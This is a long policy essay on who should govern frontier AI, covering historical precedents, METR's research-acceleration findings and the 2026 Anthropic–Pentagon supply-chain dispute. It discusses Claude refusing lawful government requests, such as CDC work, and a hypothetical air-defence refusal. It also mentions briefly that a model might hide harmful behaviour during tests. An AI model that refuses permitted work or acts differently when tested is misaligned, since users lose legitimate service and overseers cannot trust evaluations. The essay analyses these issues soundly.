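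Breaking up monopolies took longer. A "trust" combined competing companies by giving their shares to the same trustees. Standard Oil, which refined about 90% of the country's oil, formed one in 1882. Congress outlawed trusts in the Sherman Act of 1890, but in 1895 the Supreme Court let a company keep more than 90% of sugar refining, ruling that the act didn't cover manufacturing. In 1908 the court applied the act against a hatters' union that had organised a boycott. In 1911, after further cases and a change of mood in Washington, it upheld the break-up of Standard Oil into 34 companies, 21 years after Congress passed the act.

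Today's AI companies are in some ways much easier to restrain. They have no armies and collect no taxes. A letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, whereas American officials can reach a San Francisco company the same day. Companies that must keep raising money also give the government chances to impose conditions, as the loan of 1773 did. The time these reforms took is more worrying. Amodei points out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legal process lasting 21 years would end long after the models it first dealt with had gone out of use.

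### Approval before release

Aircraft and medicines are useful but can kill people if they are badly designed or made, so in most countries companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell them. Amodei proposes rules for AI modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves American aircraft designs. An outside evaluator would test any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, checking for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those grounds.

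The United States developed its rules for medicines over 56 years, mostly in response to disasters. A 1906 law punished false labels but let companies sell untested drugs. In 1937 a company killed more than 100 people with a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and prosecutors could charge it only with misleading labelling. The next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad, Congress also required evidence that a drug worked. Aviation regulation developed faster because the industry wanted it. Crashes frightened customers, and manufacturers supported the 1926 law that introduced federal licences for pilots and aircraft.

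Licensing gave power to regulators, though companies can challenge their decisions in court and Congress can change the regulators' powers. It also helped established companies, which can afford the tests. This is a reason for caution about Amodei's proposal, since Anthropic could pay for an evaluation more easily than a small competitor could. Regulators can also become dependent on the companies they supervise. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the crashes, though, the FAA could still ground every 737 MAX in the United States, and it did so for 20 months.

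These rules work well against accidents because the manufacturer, the customer and the regulator all want the plane to stay in the air. They do much less when the owner wants to cause harm. A safe airliner can still carry prisoners to a secret jail, and the main international aviation treaty, signed in 1944, doesn't cover military, customs or police aircraft. Similarly, Soviet psychiatrists forced dissidents to take haloperidol, an antipsychotic that doctors elsewhere prescribed as an ordinary medicine.

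Death-row prisoners in Texas and Oklahoma once asked the US Food and Drug Administration to intervene because it had not approved lethal injection drugs for use in executions. It declined, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court held that courts could not review that decision. A regulator with the power to block AI models might be just as reluctant to stop the police from using an approved model to search everybody's messages. Amodei seems to recognise this limit, because he deals with abuse by the state separately and proposes other laws against it, including a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

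AI is also harder to test than a plane, which has one main job and behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. A general-purpose model has countless uses and might hide harmful behaviour during tests. Politicians could also gain more from influencing AI approvals than airliner approvals, because the regulator could favour a loyal company or punish a critical one. Amodei asks for protection against such favouritism but doesn't explain in detail how it would work.

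### Who seems to belong in charge

Choosing a historical comparison for AI often means choosing who should control it. People who compare AI to electricity tend to ask how the country can adopt it faster, while those who remember the Clipper chip look for ways to keep the government out.

| If AI is like | The natural holder of control seems to be | The policy that seems to follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
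| Railways and electricity | The government, working with national industry | Build data centres and train engineers |
| Encryption | Citizens | Let anyone publish and run models |
| The East India Company and the trusts | Legislatures and courts | Break up the largest AI companies or take over their public functions |
| Aircraft and medicines | An expert regulator | Test models and block the dangerous ones |
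| Nuclear weapons | A few governments | Limit who may build the strongest models, and inspect them |

Vermeer tries to base the choice of model on facts about AI. He thinks nuclear controls are a useful model if AI turns out to be very dangerous and to need scarce equipment that inspectors can monitor. If the risks are small, he would look to the internet, which the US government paid for at first and then largely left private engineers to run. For AI that is dangerous but easy to build, he prefers genetic engineering as the model. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming them.

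The Asilomar pause worked because a small group of researchers agreed about the danger. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. His work broke Chinese rules, and other researchers who knew about it had not stopped it. Vermeer also notes that even many of those who signed a 2023 call to pause AI development ignored it.

His approach is sensible, but "AI" covers products that belong in different rows of the table. A frontier model in a guarded data centre is somewhat like a nuclear plant, while an open-weight model on a laptop is closer to encryption software. The best comparison can also change over time. Amodei thinks the strongest systems may, perhaps soon, come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, in which case he would want stricter rules.

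Governments can borrow from several of these histories at once, but the policies conflict. The history of encryption might support publishing a model's weights, but regulators could not then ground the model as they would an unsafe plane. Strict licensing may leave only a few companies able to build frontier models, which makes inspection easier but gives those companies more of the power that made the East India Company so hard to control. Breaking them up would reduce that power but give the regulator more laboratories to monitor.

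## Is anything about AI without precedent?

*Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) argues that, compared with nuclear weapons, AI has capabilities that are hard to measure, changes extraordinarily fast and is bound up with the interests of a handful of companies. No single history fits AI, but a feature that sets it apart from nuclear weapons may still be shared with another technology. The table therefore compares a frontier model with three earlier technologies on seven features that affect who can control it.

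| Feature | Frontier AI model | Nuclear technology | Electricity | Encryption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate civil and military forms | No | Partly, since reactor fuel and bombs usually need different enrichment | No | No |
| Scarce physical input | Advanced chips | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None that a few countries controlled | None |
| Origin | Private companies | Governments | Mostly private companies | Governments, then universities and companies |
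| Cost of copying | Almost nothing for the weights, though running them takes compute | High, since every bomb needs its own material | High, since somebody has to build every motor and power line | Almost nothing |
| Need for human operators | Low, and it can replace people in other jobs | Low for launching a weapon, high for building and maintaining it | Low in a power station, high in the factories it supplies | None once installed |
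| Maker's choices govern its conduct after sale | Yes, over an open-ended range of requests | Hardly, apart from locks against unauthorised use | No | Slightly, through key lengths or built-in government access |
| Speed of change relative to law | Large gains within months, while laws take years | Under seven years from the discovery of fission to the bomb, then a US law within a year | Decades | 23 years from public-key encryption to nearly free retail export |

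Most of AI's features have precedents. Private companies supplied electricity to both hospitals and barracks, and encryption software was as easy to copy as a model's weights. The worry about dual use is also old. Kritski and Almeida recall that Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966, warned that armies would adapt civilian AI.

Some of these old features had not occurred together before. A frontier model needs a scarce input, as a bomb does, but once trained it is as easy to copy as encryption software. A government might therefore control quite well who builds such models and still lose control of one through a single theft. Easy copying also matters more when the copy can do a job. Electric motors replaced muscle, but a factory had to buy each one, whereas a ministry with enough compute can run 10,000 copies of a model that does a clerk's work. Private companies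 have long made weapons, but governments usually specified what they wanted, whereas Anthropic was already selling its product to ordinary businesses before the Pentagon asked for it.

An AI maker's influence over what its product will do after sale has no close parallel in the other three columns. It is harder to judge whether the speed of change is unprecedented, because AI's abilities and its use in society may change at very different rates.

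### What the maker trains a model to refuse

Arms suppliers have always had some influence over their customers, because they can refuse to sell, attach conditions or withhold spare parts. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition on to Ukraine. Germany complied, but the ammunition would have worked just as well without Swiss permission. Engineers can also build limits into a product. Some makers of civilian drones have programmed them not to take off near airports, which requires an engineer to specify each forbidden place in advance.

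A language model acquires its limits differently, through training. After the model has learned to predict text, its maker gives it many sample requests and rewards the kinds of answers the maker wants. The rewards change the model's weights, creating tendencies that also affect how it answers requests that were not in the samples. A model that has learned not to help someone stalk a former partner may also refuse to compile a file on a journalist, although nobody wrote a rule about journalists. The maker cannot be sure how far a tendency will extend, and the customer cannot determine this by inspecting the weights. Both have to test the model, and their tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of.

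When a government uses an AI model trained by a private company, the company partly decides what the model will refuse to do. Suppose a government orders 1,000 officials to draw up lists of protesters. Each official decides whether to obey, and the government can dismiss those who refuse. If it gives the work to 1,000 copies of one model instead, the copies will tend to respond alike because they had the same training. Their refusal could be more effective than human refusal, since no willing colleague could take over. But their obedience would be just as uniform, and a government that obtained a more compliant version would overcome every refusal at once.

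Amodei proposes strengthening democratic constraint by training autonomous weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate oversight, including court orders, legislation and senior commanders. He also proposes giving judges or a legal review panel an off switch. Somebody would have to decide beforehand whom a weapon trained this way should obey when a president and a court disagree, and it is hard to say who that should be. The company would be answering a constitutional question that voters never asked it to answer, and the president's own officials might choose the president.

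The economist Robin Hanson, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #191*, points out that once AI is in charge of something important, powerful people may press its makers to slant it. Outsiders would find such pressure hard to detect, because if a new version of a model stops refusing a request, the change looks much like an ordinary correction. The Pentagon worries instead that a supplier might slant a model against its customer, and the D.C. Circuit accepted Anthropic's role in training Claude as a source of supply risk.

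The maker's influence has limits. A model can respond only to the information it is given, and an analyst who asks it to list the names in 500 messages needn't mention that the writers are on strike. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar point in 2024. In summarising it, their list of essays, *At a glance*, compares trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model to refuse less, which takes far less compute than training a new one. So trained-in refusals restrain a government most when it rents a model and has no other supplier with an equally capable one.

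### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built businesses, habits and careers around it, and change has become slow and expensive. When phone apps first asked for a user's location, for example, few people expected police to buy the records. Now that the practice is well known, brokers earn money from it, agencies rely on it, and Congress still hasn't stopped it. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse.

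Amodei describes facing the dilemma in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know exactly how, so it feared that detailed laws would target the wrong risks. It had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety rules, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. It therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their tests and report serious incidents. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation. The uncertainty was real, but waiting also suited Anthropic because it would have had to comply with the stricter laws.

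The faster a technology changes, the less time there is to act between too early and too late. The best public evidence on AI's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing staff. They concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

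The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that figure very uncertain.

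In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate, that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even an accurate figure for individuals would not carry over to a whole company. If coding takes up half of a project and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses similar reasoning to warn against judging research speed by the amount of code.

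METR's own figure may be too high, because the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check and because progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may also understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it would risk giving others a road map for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

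The acceleration was also much harder to see in released models. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at those models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. A legislature that watched only the products on sale could reasonably have made that mistake. Anthropic's own published estimate was also lower than METR's. Infobae reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it counted newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

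If Congress takes three years to pass a law, models will by then have made as much progress as they used to make in six years, assuming METR's central estimate is right and the pace holds. Across METR's range, the figure is between about four and nine years. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down.

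Nuclear technology also advanced quickly, but the law caught up because the government owned the technology and because a bomb still required uranium and large plants years later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the same history at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project would have taken about three months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that the Americans would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. The paper argues that people would still need as long as ever to think, argue and learn from mistakes. But METR measured the pace of AI development in one company, and a doubling there does not mean that everything else AI affects is moving twice as fast.

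### The case for normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think people pay too much attention to progress in the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades. They distinguish inventing a method from turning it into products and from getting people to adopt those products. An example in Jotwell, an online law journal, is a new language model, a legal research tool based on it, and law firms that have yet to adopt the tool.

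Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is the electric factory. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with electric power and left everything else in place, which gained them little. The large gains came from rearranging the whole factory and retraining its workers, which took about 40 years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, so institutions have many opportunities to intervene even if AI learns to improve itself. They also fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

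Some of the 2026 evidence supports them. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan reported that models' accuracy had risen dramatically over about two years while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent with a 70% success rate might always complete the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. A company can safely automate part of its work with the first agent but not with the second. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. METR likewise found that people still directed the research at Anthropic, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

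Other evidence suggests that adoption is speeding up. The 2025 essay cited an estimate that Americans used generative AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, because it could grow this fast if software companies ran coding agents all night while most other businesses worked as before. But customers who spend that much more each year are probably doing more than experimenting.

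Narayanan says in the keynote that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Research that goes twice as fast with AI's help is a step in that direction but falls well short of it. Narayanan argues that even with full self-improvement, medicine would still have to wait for clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years. The evidence of 2026 cannot settle this dispute between Narayanan and the critics, because METR measured how fast models were improving, while the dispute is about what happens to the rest of society afterwards.

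The framework is less reassuring about power than about jobs. An economy changes slowly because millions of businesses must reorganise, but a government that wants to read its citizens' messages needs only one agency to adopt AI. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations expected significant friction in military and government deployment too, and a secret police force may be no better organised than other offices. Still, it can start with the databases it already has and tolerate errors that would ruin a bank. Thompson, summarising Narayanan and Kapoor's view, notes that powerful monopolies are also normal for a new technology.

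The advice to intervene at deployment works best when whoever deploys the AI answers to someone else. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and courts before it lets a model choose treatments. When a government deploys a model against its own citizens, many of the officials who could delay the project work for that government. The project may also be secret, so the public may learn of it only after the government depends on it, which is when Collingridge expected change to be hardest.

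## Can a company limit what a government does with its model?

When officials secretly use a model against their own citizens, the company that supplied it may be the only outsider able to object. Anthropic tried to object in advance by writing limits into its contract with the Pentagon. Two courts later heard the dispute, but neither stopped the Pentagon from using another company's model for the purposes Anthropic had tried to restrict.

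### From contract talks to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Anthropic limited the military's use of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for the military, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon apparently saw no danger in these restrictions at the time, because it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

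In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted every restriction removed, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. In a strategy document on January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. The document also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*. Hegseth therefore made this demand of every supplier, more than six weeks before his ultimatum to Anthropic.

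Amodei spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. During this time, an Anthropic executive asked a defence software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael later cited the executive's question as a reason for distrust.

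On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government make companies supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

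Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google sell to the military, so the ban, taken literally, would have stopped them from renting Anthropic the data centres that Claude runs on. The government later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth this power.

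Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and one of the designations. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other, because it did not want judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. The United States was then fighting Iran, and the military used Claude in that war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

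### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth had used two statutes that define a supply-chain risk in similar but not identical words.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A 2011 defence act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
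| Court that reviewed Hegseth's decision | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25) |

Lin held that Section 3252 is about covert attacks. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law required him to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with the company.

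In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law. They read "any person" to include a friendly supplier, and "manipulate" to cover changes made without meaning harm. In their view, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, which may prevent the government from using a function it needs. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law applies to a supplier's actions whatever its motive. On this reading, it made little difference that Anthropic can't reach Claude after the Pentagon installs it, because the training has already happened.

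Katsas also pointed to evidence that Claude had refused government requests more than once. The refusals that Lin discusses took place at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. These refusals show that a trained refusal can interfere with legitimate government work, but they are weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

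Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government call any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials dislike. The National Law Review adds that a software company could be called one merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

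The best argument for the majority is that Congress chose broader words in 2018. But every product has limits that somebody designed, and if designing a limit counts as manipulation, the law covers nearly every Pentagon supplier. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

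The two courts could reach different results without contradicting each other about the statutes, and Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Their findings on the government's motive are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. The findings differ partly because the courts reviewed different acts. Lin had to judge the angry posts in which Trump and Hegseth announced a government-wide ban, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower decision about the Pentagon's own supply chain. But in the memo that served as the main justification for the designations, Michael also complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, which supports Lin's view.

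The Pentagon may now exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it. Other agencies can still use Claude, and contractors can still use it in business unrelated to the Pentagon. By mid-October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion widely, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

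On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

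### The Pentagon's case

Civilian control of the armed forces means that soldiers answer to elected leaders. A supplier that decides which lawful missions its product may serve takes a share of that control without answering to American voters, who can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying an essential tool while keeping control over its lawful uses.

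The practical worry is that Claude might refuse a request at a critical moment. Suppose an air-defence unit uses a model to sort incoming missiles from decoys, and the model declines because the request resembles autonomous targeting. People could die before anyone found a way around the refusal. *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would hardware. Lin replied that this is equally true of every other company's model. But Anthropic openly trains Claude on broad principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom, and nobody can say exactly which military requests those principles might lead it to refuse.

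Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No commander could work that way in battle. But Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, said under oath that the company never wanted a role in approving operations. *Anthropic vs DoW 6* quotes a clause Anthropic offered, which stated that the company had no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

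The Pentagon says it does not intend to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two contractual limits would seldom have interfered with an operation, and the argument about lives applies mainly to what Claude might refuse because of its training. The Pentagon can reply that it is not always clear what the limits cover. Searching a large set of messages for a terrorist cell might count as mass surveillance, and officials don't want to argue with a vendor about whether it does.

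In November Michael described much wider restrictions, saying on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That conflicts with RedState's account, in which Anthropic allowed Claude to be used to develop weapons and set only the two limits.

### Anthropic's case

Amodei made a technical argument and a legal one in his emails. The technical argument was that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A manufacturer is well placed to know its product's limits, and few people would object if an aircraft maker stated its plane's maximum load. But the argument weakens as models improve, and a customer may accept the risk.

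The legal argument was that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An "any lawful use" term protects citizens only as well as the law does, and American agencies can already buy location records that they would need a warrant to demand. This argument will apply until the law changes, no matter how good the models become. It is also a political judgment, and Anthropic has no more authority than any other company to make it for the country.

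A company doesn't need public authority to turn down a customer. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Anthropic never claimed a right to keep its contract. Anthropic has a much stronger case for being free to refuse a sale than for setting the rules for military AI.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, joined the free-speech organisation FIRE in supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, FIRE (2026) argued that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's choices in designing Claude, including its safeguards. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation also holds that citizens' privacy should not depend on a company's choice. The negotiations support this view, because Anthropic gave up most of its military restrictions in private talks and could have given up the remaining two in the same way. Its limit on surveillance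 also protected only Americans.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

In February a senior official said that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to drop, for their Pentagon work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026). The Pentagon also wanted an "all lawful purposes" standard for both classified and unclassified work. The official said that one of the three companies had accepted this standard and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic, without naming the one that had accepted. The official had an interest in making Anthropic look isolated.

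OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours after the government punished Anthropic. The deal put its models on classified systems, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to Anthropic staff. He was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, so the memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI's safeguards can do.

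Small differences in contract wording can determine whether a clause restricts the government. A clause that forbids surveillance "in violation of the law" adds almost nothing to an "any lawful use" term, because such surveillance is already illegal, whereas one that forbids analysing bulk data on Americans even where the law allows it is a real restriction. For that restriction to work, the supplier also has to be able to find out when the government breaks it.

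Anthropic's two limits went further than the law, but the company couldn't check whether the Pentagon was obeying them. Lin describes the military usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the monitoring software couldn't block anything. The company depended on Pentagon lawyers to apply the contract and on officials to report violations. An official who gets an improper order can still point to such a clause, and a journalist who learns of a violation has a clearer story. But the clause would do little to stop a department that had decided to break the contract secretly.

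### One refusal among several suppliers

If several companies offer equally good models, the Pentagon can get what it wants unless all of them refuse. If four suppliers each had an independent 50% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time. If the government's treatment of one company scared all four and lowered each one's chance of refusing to 25%, that figure would fall to about 0.4%. The companies could agree to refuse together, but American competition law can treat an agreement among rivals not to deal with a customer as an illegal boycott.

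In practice the models are not interchangeable, and replacing one takes time. Military staff had built Claude into much of their work, and Hegseth himself allowed six months for the switch. Anthropic's refusal therefore caused some expense and a delay, though the delay was only a few months for most of the work.

A company has more bargaining power when it sells something nobody else has. In April 2026, a month after the designations, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using it. The government was willing to work with a supposed supply-chain risk when it needed the product. But there is no public sign that Anthropic used Mythos to win back its limits on military use, and Hegseth's threat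 to invoke the Defense Production Act suggests that the government may simply order a supplier it can't replace to deliver.

A company must also be able to survive the punishment for refusing. Anthropic told Lin that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and that more than 100 corporate customers had contacted it with concerns. Yet it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Most of its customers were outside the government, and Lin's injunction had stopped Hegseth from cutting it off from every military contractor. A small drone-software firm that earns most of its money from the Pentagon could hardly take the same risk.

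The dispute did make the Pentagon's demands public. The lawsuits put Michael's memo and the negotiators' emails on the record, where voters and legislators could read them and see how the government treated a company that refused. Most military contracts never get that much attention. If Anthropic had accepted the term quietly, as at least one rival apparently did, the public would probably have learned much less.

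Even a complete victory in court would not bring back Anthropic's two limits. Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims but wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, because the lawsuits were about how the government had treated Anthropic.

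## Should governments or companies control the most capable models?

The courts left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere. They did not have to consider who should decide when a model is safe to release, who gets it first and who can withdraw it. Companies made nearly all of these decisions until 2026, when the Trump administration began to make some of them too. Four questions help to compare companies and governments as decision-makers: who can remove them, who can see what they do, what happens if they abuse this power, and how well each arrangement stops other people from using a model to cause a catastrophe.

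### From testing to ownership

Governments can control AI models to very different degrees.

| Form of control | What the government can do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary testing | Examine a model before release and advise the company | US agreements with AI companies since 2024 |
| Early access | Get the model before other early users, and help to choose those users | The executive order of June 2026 |
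| Licensing | Forbid a release until the company meets set conditions | Medicines and airliners |
| A single national project | Build and own the strongest models itself | The US nuclear monopoly after 1946 |

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs the voluntary tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models for testing since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that those three companies agreed to do the same in May 2026. Each company still decides whether to release its model, so a bad result matters only if the company takes it seriously or fears what officials might do next. The institute likes this arrangement because it needs no new law. It warns that if the government gains the power to block releases,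 later administrations will use it for political ends.

### The US government's interventions in 2026

The administration went further after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, in April. On June 2, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other early users, and would choose those users together with officials. By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

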